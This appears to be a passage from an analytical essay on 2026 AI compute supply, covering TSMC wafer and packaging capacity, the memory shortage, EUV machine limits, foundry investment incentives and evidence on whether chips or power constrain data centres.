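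Packaging has become less of a worry. Analysts expect TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Customers can also use packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, or Intel's rival process, which Google and Amazon are adopting to some extent. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC now plans its packaging around the supply of 3nm wafers, because packaging lines can't run without dies. In October TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS was strong and that the company would provide enough CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

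### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers had too few factories when the AI boom began. They lost money in 2023 and, by Patel's account, built almost no new factories for three or four years. AI companies then began to want much more memory per processor. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100. The four big designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch attributes about $20 billion of that increase to HBM.

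HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity. It needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, so each extra bit of HBM leaves three or four fewer bits for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Based on figures from Chiam and colleagues, HBM makes up only about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026, but at three to four times the wafer area per bit, it would use 22% to 28% of the DRAM wafers.

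AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory. Each of Nvidia's new Vera CPUs comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as the previous model and more than five times the amount of HBM in a Rubin processor.

Prices rose accordingly. In March 2026 Patel put the price of ordinary DRAM at roughly $12 a gigabyte, up from $3 or $4 the year before, and expected it to double again. At $12, the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone cost Apple about $100 more than a year earlier. He also estimated that about 30% of the big technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 would go on memory, though some of that is Nvidia's markup on the memory it buys and resells. In October, Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be up more than 780% on a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Samsung sells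 phones as well as chips, so its profit doesn't depend only on memory prices, but such a large increase is hard to explain without a rise in those prices.

The price rise has weakened memory makers' incentive to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, but they sold their 2026 HBM under contracts signed earlier, and ordinary DRAM has since become so expensive that it earns about as much or more. To get extra HBM, AI companies would have to pay above the contract price. Chiam and colleagues expected that to show up in the price negotiations for 2027.

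A memory factory takes about two years to build, and Patel says the makers didn't start until prices had been high for three to six months. He therefore expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In May 2026, Epoch also reported expectations that the shortage would last through 2027. Some makers have found ways to add capacity sooner. Micron, for example, bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chip. But a bought factory still needs the right machines, and Patel says a logic factory can't quickly become a DRAM factory.

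### What one gigawatt needs

According to Patel, a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Rubin processors needs about 55,000 wafers at 3nm, 6,000 at 5nm and 170,000 of DRAM. He doesn't give the number of processors, but Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 wafers at 3nm would make 700,000 Rubins, or a little over six per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000.

Six processors per wafer is plausible, even though a wafer yields dozens of working dies, because each processor uses more than one die and the figure probably also covers the CPUs and networking chips that go with it. The power figures are plausible too. A gigawatt divided among 350,000 processors is 2.9 kilowatts each, including cooling and everything else in the building, while Newkirk and colleagues' figures work out to 1.3 kilowatts for the much older H100. However, the two sets of wafer figures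 are not independent, because Patel founded SemiAnalysis.

The calculation then continues as follows.

- A Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, which has 192 gigabytes, so it has 288. The data centre needs 350,000 × 288, or about 100 million gigabytes.
- Each 3nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and 55,000 × 20 is 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total at about 2 million once he adds the 5nm and memory wafers, which implies about five passes for each of those.
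- He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it completes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes.
- Two million passes therefore occupy 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds up to three and a half.

The number of machines needed depends heavily on the rate of 75 wafers an hour, which is Patel's estimate and not an ASML specification. At 150 an hour, the same data centre would need only 1.7 machines.

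TSMC's accounts provide a check on the supply of 3nm wafers. Epoch estimates from TSMC's 3nm revenue and a price of about $20,000 a wafer that the company shipped about 1.3 million in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimates about 1.2 million. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's sales were $46.7 billion, and 3nm accounted for 33% of its wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). If wafers made up about 85% of total sales, as they did at the end of 2025, TSMC earned about $13 billion from 3nm in the quarter. That equals about 650,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or about 520,000 if the average price had risen to $25,000.

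The table compares what one gigawatt of Rubin systems requires with the world's yearly supply. The last column shows how many gigawatts of these systems that supply could support if nobody else used any of it.

| Input | Needed for one gigawatt | Yearly supply | Gigawatts it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 1.2–1.3 million | 22–23 |
| 3nm wafers, at the rate of late 2026 | 55,000 | 2.1–2.6 million | 38–48 |
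| 5nm wafers, 2025 | 6,000 | 2.2 million | About 360 |
| HBM, 2026 | 100 million gigabytes | About 4.4 billion gigabytes | About 43 |
| EUV passes, 2026 | 2 million | 150–180 million | 74–89 |

The wafer figures cover only TSMC, which makes nearly all of the 3nm supply. The HBM row uses 2026 demand, so actual supply may be lower. Patel estimates that chipmakers already own 250 to 300 EUV machines.

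AI gets only part of the 3nm wafer supply. If its share is just under 60%, production at the late-2026 rate is enough for about 22 to 28 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year. That is about half of the nearly 50 gigawatts that the hyperscalers' 2026 budgets could rent. It is close to the 20 gigawatts of new capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, although many of the processors in those data centers are older ones that don't use 3nm. The older processors need HBM too, so the larger figure in the HBM row doesn't mean that memory is plentiful.

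### What phones and computers can give up

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, of which $1.1 billion goes on 3nm wafers at $20,000 each. AI companies could pay twice as much for wafers and add only 2% to their costs, so they can easily outbid phone makers. But phone makers have little left to give up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones will use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. A quarter of those would be enough for two gigawatts of Rubin systems, and all of them for about eight. Some of these wafers will be freed anyway, since Apple and others are moving their phone chips to 2nm.

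Phones and PCs still use a great deal of memory, but switching its production to HBM would yield far fewer bits. A 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, according to Chiam and colleagues. But the same wafers hold only a third or a quarter as many bits when they are used for HBM, so the gain would be 20% to 27% more HBM, and less if ordinary servers took some of the wafers.

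Patel told his interviewer that SemiAnalysis expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. His analysts in Asia had seen the Chinese makers Xiaomi and Oppo halve their production of cheap and mid-range models. Yet the base case in the firm's article that month was a fall of only 10% to 15% in shipments of consumer devices. The article covers more than phones, but that hardly explains such a large gap. In the milder case, the fall frees little extra memory, because memory makers such as Samsung have probably already planned for it.

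Capacity can also shift only between products made in the same kind of factory. If a phone maker cancels a processor order, the freed 3nm line can make AI processors but not memory. This doesn't increase the supply of AI chips while memory is the limiting factor.

Patel's interviewer suggested reviving older factories instead. TSMC still has 7nm lines, and a new AI chip designed for them would be slower but perhaps good enough. Patel thought this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but that the loss would be much larger than the difference in raw speed. Large AI models run across many chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. Each older chip has less computing power, so more of the work has to cross the slow links. The 7nm lines also already have customers,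 and brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### What only new factories and machines can fix

Once buyers have shifted what they can, more supply has to come from new buildings, most of which open in 2027 and 2028. Patel expects cleanroom space to be the main limit until then. After that, he thinks chipmakers will have the space but too few EUV machines to fill it.

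Patel estimates that ASML can make about 70 EUV lithography machines a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. Each costs $300 million to $400 million. In each machine, a laser hits falling drops of tin three times to make them give off EUV light, and a series of extremely precise mirrors guides that light to the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors with a small group of specialists and can't train new ones quickly. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months. ASML's supply chain includes over 10,000 companies, and Patel says that few of them believe the AI companies' forecasts enough to expand much.

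Patel projects that about 700 EUV machines will be in use by the end of the decade. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if all of them were used for AI. This assumes that every existing machine stays in use, that none gets faster, and that the chips of 2030 need as many EUV passes per gigawatt as Rubin does. ASML is raising the power of its light source, which could make the machines faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, about a quarter of what the machines could supply. Patel argues that Musk, Anthropic and Google want similar amounts or more, so they can't all have what they want.

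But 200 gigawatts is far more than the world's data centres are expected to use on average in 2030. The IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 114 gigawatts. Patel's fully allocated EUV machines could, in one year, make chips that need well over that at full load. If the IEA is even roughly right about electricity, ASML's machines won't limit AI in 2030 unless demand for AI and the supply of power both grow much faster than the agency expects.

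## Why a foundry builds less than its customers ask for

TSMC's managers largely decided in 2023 and 2024 how many wafers the company could sell in 2026. They cut capital expenditure in both years, just as AI companies were starting to buy processors in bulk. With hindsight, they invested too little. But a foundry that builds everything its customers ask for takes a risk that those customers don't share, so even a well-run foundry will usually build less than the AI industry would like.

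### A factory ordered on a forecast

Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Ramping up means raising output and the share of dies that work. A factory approved at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

Customers discuss their plans with TSMC at least two to three years in advance, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but these plans are not orders. If a chip sells badly, its designer can order fewer wafers, while the foundry still owns the factory.

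An empty factory is expensive because most of a foundry's costs are fixed. A foundry that lost half its orders would spend somewhat less on chemicals and electricity, but it would already have paid for its machines. Accountants spread the cost of the machines over their first years of use, which is called depreciation. An analyst on the April call expected some of the 3nm machines that started work in late 2022 to be fully depreciated by 2027, after about five years. Wendell Huang replied that margins on a node are generally very high after that. A slump therefore does the most damage when a foundry has just finished building and most of the depreciation is still to come.

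Wei also doubts his customers' combined forecasts. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, if three chip designers each honestly expect to win half the market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it.

TSMC therefore checks the forecasts against other evidence. Wei said in July that his staff were following the progress of data centres, down to their buildings and racks, to make sure customers would not put TSMC's chips into storage. By October TSMC was sending teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

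### Who pays for a missing chip

Thompson argues in Stratechery that these fixed costs give TSMC reason to build cautiously. If it builds too much, it loses money on empty factories and then has to sell wafers cheaply for years. If it builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers lose far more, because each missing processor would have earned a cloud company several times what TSMC charges for the silicon. By building cautiously, TSMC avoids the risk of empty factories and leaves cloud companies with the risk of a chip shortage.

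The hyperscalers' loss is easy to overlook because it is revenue they never receive, which doesn't bankrupt a company. Thompson thinks the loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. That figure is a guess and depends on demand staying as strong as the hyperscalers say it is.

He also explains why pleading with TSMC is unlikely to work. A customer who asks for more factories is asking TSMC to accept a risk it has already declined. If customers could move their orders to a rival, however, TSMC would lose existing business in a shortage as well as miss extra sales, so it would have reason to build more. The rival's factories would also add to the supply.

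No customer wants to be the first to move to another foundry. Getting a chip working on a new process takes years, and the result may be slower or late. Thompson notes that silicon is a small part of a complete system's cost, so a lower wafer price would hardly justify the risk. Customers also face a free-rider problem, because a company that spends heavily to make Intel or Samsung a good alternative helps its competitors as much as itself. Each customer therefore sensibly stays with TSMC, even though all of them might gain from a second supplier.

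### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how large the gap between the foundry's choice and its customers' wishes could be. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that each unit of capacity costs the foundry k = 40, whether or not anyone uses it. A unit that it sells earns the foundry m = 100, before the cost of the capacity, and earns its customers a further M = 300. The foundry has to choose its capacity before it knows demand. One more unit brings in money only if demand turns out to exceed the capacity already built, so:

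expected gain from one more unit = m × (chance that demand exceeds capacity) − k

The foundry keeps building until this gain falls to zero, which happens when the chance that demand exceeds capacity is k/m, or 40%. If one company owned the whole chain, it would also count the customers' earnings and keep building until that chance fell to k/(m + M), or 10%.

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30, the foundry would build about 108 units and the single owner about 138.

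| Average result | Foundry decides | One owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity built | 108 | 138 |
| Units sold | 91 | 99 |
| Units standing idle | 16 | 40 |
| Foundry's profit | 4,840 | 4,320 |
| Customers' profit | 27,430 | 29,570 |

Building the larger amount would cost the foundry about 520 on average and gain its customers about 2,140. The foundry has no reason to take that loss for its customers' benefit. It would also do worse in bad years. If demand were only 50 units, it would earn about 700 with the smaller capacity but lose about 540 with the larger. Wei was describing this kind of loss when he said in January that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

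The table also shows that the capacity that is best for the whole chain leaves an average of 40 of the 138 units idle. These idle units are worth paying for in this example because a missing unit costs the chain 400 and an idle one costs only 40. If customers actually earn much less than 300 on each unit, the case for the extra capacity is much weaker.

### What the model leaves out

Customers could pay the foundry to build more. Suppose they contributed 30 towards each unit of capacity beyond the first 108. The foundry would then pay only 10 for each extra unit, and it would keep building until the chance of a shortage fell to 10%, as a single owner would. The customers would spend about 930 and gain about 2,140, and the foundry would be about 400 better off. A long contract that required customers to pay for wafers even if they didn't need them could have a similar effect.

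So the restraint that Thompson describes isn't inevitable, and something other than a rival could end it. Epoch reported that memory customers have already offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. But a chip designer that helped to fund a factory would expect priority for the wafers made there, and Wei said in April that TSMC does not play favourites among its customers.

The model also leaves out market power. A dominant supplier can profit from keeping its product scarce even when it is certain of demand. TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Huang told investors in January that price rises over the past few years had only covered inflation. He credited the better profits partly to factories kept full by strong demand and disciplined planning. So building cautiously raises TSMC's profits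 in good years as well as protecting it in bad ones.

Caution and market power both lead a foundry to build too little. A foundry that is only worried about empty factories should accept a customer's offer to take on the financial risk, while one that is protecting its prices might refuse.

TSMC does not appear to charge as much as it could. In July Wei said that his customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise, though he then joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. In the model, if the foundry raised its price by 100 and customers still wanted as many units, m would double to 200 and the foundry would build about 125 units instead of 108. TSMC's moderate prices leave most of the gain from each extra wafer to its customers, which gives TSMC less reason to make more.

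The model also has only one period, while a real factory lasts for many years. An analyst pointed out in January that revenue from a TSMC node now peaks in its fourth or fifth year of production, compared with the second or third in the past. TSMC can also convert 5nm machines to 3nm work. Longer-lasting demand and convertible machines make an early or oversized factory less risky, because TSMC can probably find other uses for it later. A foundry can also commit in stages, buying land first, then putting up a building, and ordering most of the machines only when it is surer of demand.

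Finally, the model assumes that the foundry can build as much as it wants. A shortage of machines, permits or trained engineers would hold back even a reckless foundry. Wei also said in January that he worried whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for his factories to expand.

### What TSMC and its customers have spent

TSMC spent $167 billion on new capacity and other long-lived assets from 2021 to 2025, about $66 billion of it in the first two years and $101 billion in the last three.

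| Year | TSMC's capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | About $33 billion a year on average |
| 2023 | About $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (plan) | $60–64 billion |

In 2021, when the pandemic had left chips scarce and TSMC had high hopes for 5G phones, the company announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years. It spent about $96 billion. Analysts asked for a new three-year figure in January, April and July 2026, and Huang declined each time. TSMC's managers may not want to make another large promise after the one they made during the 2021 shortage.

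Hyperscalers' budgets have grown faster than TSMC's. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The middle of TSMC's planned range is up about 52%. TSMC invested about 10 cents for every dollar the four companies spent in 2025, and would invest about 8.6 cents in 2026.

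That supports Thompson's claim that TSMC is expanding more slowly than its customers. But comparing spending in dollars exaggerates the difference, because part of the hyperscalers' increase pays for more expensive memory, not more processors. Rising prices also inflate TSMC's spending, but to a lesser extent. Wei gave rising machine prices as one reason for the larger budget in July, and 2nm capacity costs substantially more per wafer than 3nm.

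Thompson probably also overstates how much damage TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024 had done by the time he wrote. Designers of AI processors could outbid phone makers for wafers until those processors began moving to 3nm.

### How the 2026 plan grew

TSMC raised its spending plan twice during 2026, and its sales forecast three times.

| Earnings call | Capital budget for 2026 | Forecast sales growth in 2026 | New capacity |
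|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% | More land in Arizona, second factory there brought forward |
| April | High end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% | 3nm factories in Tainan, Arizona and Japan |
| July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% | A further $100 billion for Arizona |
| October | $60–64 billion | About 44% | Another 3nm factory in Tainan |

Wei sounded most anxious in January. He had asked the cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he was "quite satisfied" with their answers. He had also checked their finances, which he found much healthier than TSMC's. But when an analyst asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know. He expected the new spending to narrow the gap between supply and demand only in 2028 and 2029.

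In April Wei was more willing to act. He was pulling construction and equipment deliveries forward, and he announced the new 3nm factories, contrary to TSMC's usual practice. One analyst asked whether TSMC might spend more to stop its customers from turning to rivals. Wei said no, explaining that TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand and did not take competitors into account.

By July his answer had changed. Asked whether TSMC considered competitive pressure when it expanded, he said it always did and "that's number one." He said the gap between demand and supply was very big and customers were pressing him to close it. He thought demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he couldn't rule out a dip before then.

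In October, according to Wallstreetcn, Wei said that TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented speed and had no intention of leaving business to others. The statement fits Thompson's theory that only competition would make TSMC bolder, but it is less of a change from January than it sounds. Wei had already said in April that TSMC did not leave any business on the table, and in all four calls he was talking to shareholders who wanted to hear about growth.

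### Does "caution" still describe the company?

The number of building sites suggests that the foundry doesn't build less than its customers ask for. Wallstreetcn mentions almost 25 projects under way worldwide in one passage and almost 20 factories in another. The smaller number matches Wei's breakdown of 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. The larger one may include other kinds of project.

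TSMC can still slow some of this expansion if orders weaken. Its plans for Arizona now total $265 billion, but Wei told investors in July that he could not give a firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

TSMC's 2026 budget is a large increase in dollars, but the company is reinvesting almost the same share of its sales as before. Capital expenditure was about 33% of sales in 2024 and 34% in 2025, when sales grew by 35.9% to $122 billion. If sales grow by 44% in 2026, the middle of the budget will be about 35% of sales. Huang said in April that sales should continue to outgrow capital expenditure if the company did its job right.

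A company that follows this pattern expands when its sales grow, and does not invest much more just because its customers predict a boom. This is further evidence against calling TSMC a governor, because its budget grows faster when AI grows faster.

TSMC is not short of money either. In the first nine months of 2026 its operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion (Taiwan dollars), and it spent about NT$1.3 trillion, or 54% of that, on capital expenditure. Its cash and securities rose from $98 billion to $126 billion. It could have funded a much larger programme without borrowing.

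But TSMC may not have been able to spend the money on anything useful. Its capital expenditure was $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. To reach even the bottom of its range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth, about a quarter more than in the second. That would fit with machines arriving late, but it doesn't prove that TSMC is behind, because payments can bunch at the end of a year and TSMC repeated the range in October. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion, but in October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply.

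"Caution" therefore describes the TSMC of 2023 and 2024 quite well. In late 2026 the company is still careful about how much of its sales it reinvests, but for the next year or so the supply of finished buildings and machines probably limits it more than its managers' caution does. The test will be its 2027 budget, which the company said in October it was too early to disclose. Wallstreetcn reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. If TSMC spends 35% of its sales, a budget of $75 billion would imply sales growth of about 22% in 2027, and $90 billion would imply about 46%. Budgeting $90 billion while expecting 22% growth would be a bigger risk than TSMC has taken in recent years.

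### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

A rival would give TSMC a reason to build more even before the rival won many orders. Suppose that in the model, each unit the foundry can't supply also loses it 100 of later business because the customer moves away. A missed sale then costs 200 rather than 100, and the foundry keeps building until the chance of a shortage falls to 20%, at about 125 units instead of 108. But if the rival took a large share of the market, TSMC would expect less demand for its own wafers and might build less, so Thompson's prediction of more factories is safer for the industry as a whole than for TSMC.

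When asked about rivals, Wei usually says there are no shortcuts. He said in January that a customer needs two to three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, and then one to two years to ramp up production. That protects TSMC for now, because customers angry about the shortage can't leave quickly. But customers who do leave won't come back quickly either, so TSMC has to worry about losing them well before its sales figures show it.

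Intel has the US government's support, and Wei calls it a formidable competitor, although it is also a TSMC customer. Baker said Intel had empty factories, which would let it add supply sooner than a company that had to build new ones. Intel has made some progress in packaging, where its EMIB process competes with TSMC's, and Wei says he welcomes this. He told investors that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight in July that it was limiting his customers' growth. A chip that Intel packages can also still contain dies made by TSMC. Wei was less relaxed about competition in wafers, which bring in most of TSMC's revenue.

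Samsung may be better placed to pay for an expansion, since the memory shortage has made it very profitable. It has signed deals to make chips for Tesla, and it makes the LPU, a processor Nvidia obtained by buying another business. An analyst on the April call thought investors saw the LPU as the first real success for Samsung's foundry in AI. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation of the chip. The LPU is only one product, and Nvidia inherited it, so it is weak evidence that Samsung can attract AI designers who are free to choose their foundry.

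A shortage of EUV machines limits how much a rival can add to the world's chip capacity. Until ASML can make more, a new Samsung factory may take machines that TSMC would otherwise have bought, in which case the world gains few extra wafers. Thompson's argument that a rival's investment would come on top of TSMC's therefore holds better for the end of the decade than for 2027. Intel's empty factories would be an exception if they already have the right machines.

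Terafab is Elon Musk's plan to build a chip factory for his own companies. When an analyst asked about it in April, Wei again said there were no shortcuts. By October he was in talks with the project about whether TSMC could use its capacity. He left open who would own the factory and how the two sides would cooperate, but according to Wallstreetcn, he insisted that TSMC run it. TSMC was also studying other sites in Texas for itself.

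If those talks succeed and Musk's side pays for the factory, TSMC would get more capacity without bearing most of the risk that the factory might stand empty. This is close to the case in the model where customers pay for the extra units. It would also turn a possible rival into a partner, so the shortage could ease without TSMC losing its dominance. But the talks may fail, and an agreement reached in 2027 would add few wafers before 2030.

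Baker hopes TSMC will expand just enough to keep Intel and Samsung small while still leaving chips scarce. The lead times make that very hard to do deliberately, because TSMC would have to estimate in 2026 both the demand for AI and its rivals' output in 2030. A modest error in either estimate could produce a glut or give a rival a large share of the market. If Wei means what he said in October about leaving no business to others, he would accept some risk of a glut to avoid losing customers.

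Baker also predicts that Intel or Samsung will eventually lose discipline and force the others to follow. By July 2026, TSMC had raised its budget without waiting for either company. Wei attributed the increase to stronger demand, pressure from customers and more expensive machines, and on the same call he said competition is the first thing he considers. TSMC may therefore relax its restraint for fear of losing customers, before any rival has built enough capacity to take many of them.

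## How to tell which shortage sets the pace

If TSMC expands production, the extra wafers will speed up AI only where there is power to run the processors made from them. Executives and analysts have disagreed since late 2025 about whether power or chip supply is the tighter limit. Several may have been right about their own companies at the time, but prices and contracts are a better guide than their statements.

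### The smallest input decides

The scarcest input sets the total for a single company just as it does for the whole industry. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2025 that new capacity "consists of power, data center and chips", according to Digital Commerce 360, so:

running processors = the smallest of (power ÷ power per processor, processors delivered, places in finished buildings)

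As an invented example, suppose a company has 300 megawatts of power, 120,000 processors and room for 150,000. Each processor draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Situation | Processors it can power | Processors it owns | Running | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| It buys 50,000 more processors | 100,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
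| It gets 90 more megawatts instead | 130,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 |

The extra processors add nothing until more power arrives. But 90 megawatts is enough to make chips the new limit, so the company's chief executive could truthfully blame power one quarter and chips the next.

The ratio of processors to power can change. If a new processor does twice the work of the old one for one and a half times the power, 300 megawatts will run about 67,000 of them, which do the work of 133,000 old ones, a third more computing from the same power. The company can also slow its processors down, because power use usually falls faster than speed. If a processor kept 90% of its speed on 80% of the power, the company could run all 120,000 on 288 megawatts and do the work of 108,000 at full speed. The 20,000 stored processors are therefore worth something even without more power, though not much.

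The formula applies to each company or site, and the industry can be short of both inputs at once. Suppose a second company has power for 150,000 processors but owns only 100,000. Together they own 220,000 processors and have power for 250,000, yet they run only 200,000. They could run all 220,000 if the first company leased its 20,000 spare processors to the second.

### Who blamed what

On 30 October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point, according to The Stack. Amazon's cloud business had added 3.8 gigawatts of power in the previous 12 months. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes the company as saying it was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia".

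Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a stronger statement at about the same time, on a podcast with Sam Altman. TechRadar reports him as saying that Microsoft had chips in its inventory that he couldn't plug in. In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that a company that can't build fast enough close to power "may" end up with such chips. But he added that this was his problem today, so Microsoft probably did have processors in storage, though he didn't give a number. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for processors, so his complaint was as much about finished buildings as about electricity.

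By January 2026, Wei was telling investors that silicon was the bottleneck. According to Stratechery, he said he had also asked about turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling, and that everything was "so far, so good". In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was firmly in a "silicon shortage phase", after earlier periods when packaging and power were the problem.

According to The Transcript Desk, Baker in May relayed the view of an investor who runs data centre infrastructure at a large private-equity firm, though Baker wasn't sure which one. The investor used to name energy and chips as the main obstacles but now considered zoning and approval much more important. In June, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES named power as the main obstacle.

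All of these people had an interest in what they said. Nadella was answering a question about whether a glut of compute was coming, and shareholders would find a shortage of power reassuring. Wei had a large budget to justify. The customer he quoted had told him to ignore every other bottleneck, as a customer who wanted more wafers would. But these interests don't explain the disagreement very well, since an executive who wants to show strong demand can blame either shortage.

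Which shortage a company notices first depends partly on its business. An infrastructure investor constructs buildings for tenants who often bring their own processors, so a refused permit hurts it long before a chip shortage does. Region matters too, because a wafer shortage affects TSMC's customers wherever they build, while a power shortage may affect only one region, such as Virginia or Amsterdam.

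The speakers were also talking about different years. A company installing processors in 2026 uses power it arranged years earlier, while a developer looking for a site in 2026 needs power and permits near the end of the decade. Wei and Baker's investor could both be right, because chips could limit the data centres that open now and zoning could limit the ones that open later.

### Signs to look for

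Each kind of shortage should leave different traces.

| Sign | If chips are short | If powered buildings are short |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in storage | Few | Many |
| Powered halls without processors | Many | Few |
| Rent for a running processor | High | High |
| Price of getting power quickly | Close to normal | Far above normal |
| Chip suppliers' margins | Rising | Flat or falling |
| Long commitments | Mostly for chips and memory | Mostly for power and sites |

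Processor rent is the easiest of these measures to observe. It shows whether compute is scarce, but it can't show on its own which shortage is responsible. The rent covers the chip, the building and the electricity together, so a shortage of any of them raises the price.

Processors for rent were very scarce for most of 2026. Early in the year, Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken. Neoclouds are companies that buy processors mainly to rent them out. By October, rents for Nvidia's H200 had risen 160% since January, and rents for the newer B200 had risen 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. It cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which got the figures from Ornn, a company that tracks rental prices. Rents for the H100 were up 35%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent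 than in January, though processors normally lose value as they age. On 21 October, an executive at Nebius, a neocloud, said prices were still rising and he expected to sell all of the company's 2027 capacity, according to the Korean news agency Newspim.

Rents for Nvidia's B300 began to fall in mid-October, and those for the H200 and B200 followed in early November. Parekh reports that by the end of November, Ornn's index had fallen from its peak by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200. The H200's rent was still more than twice its January level, and the B200's was about twice.

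The fall got attention because of SpaceX, which rents processors to Anthropic and Google. SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell processors from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It also said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was now offering them to others for about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Neither company had confirmed this when Sen reported it in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

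Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 processors. He said rents for large, complete training clusters were still rising, as was SpaceX's average rent, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk would be expected to say this because SpaceX rents out clusters, but New Street Research, an investment research firm, also doubted that prices were collapsing. It thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers close to the price that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

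Other evidence suggests the easing went beyond one company. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI startups that had committed to more servers than they needed. Baker's statement in May that every processor was running at full utilisation was probably no longer true by the end of November.

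Compute itself had probably become less scarce, at least for small customers, because rents for processors already running fell while servers went unsold. If the servers had gone unsold only because buyers had nowhere to plug them in, those rents should have stayed high. The shortage eased partly because new American rules stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which freed that capacity for other customers.

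### What the other signs show

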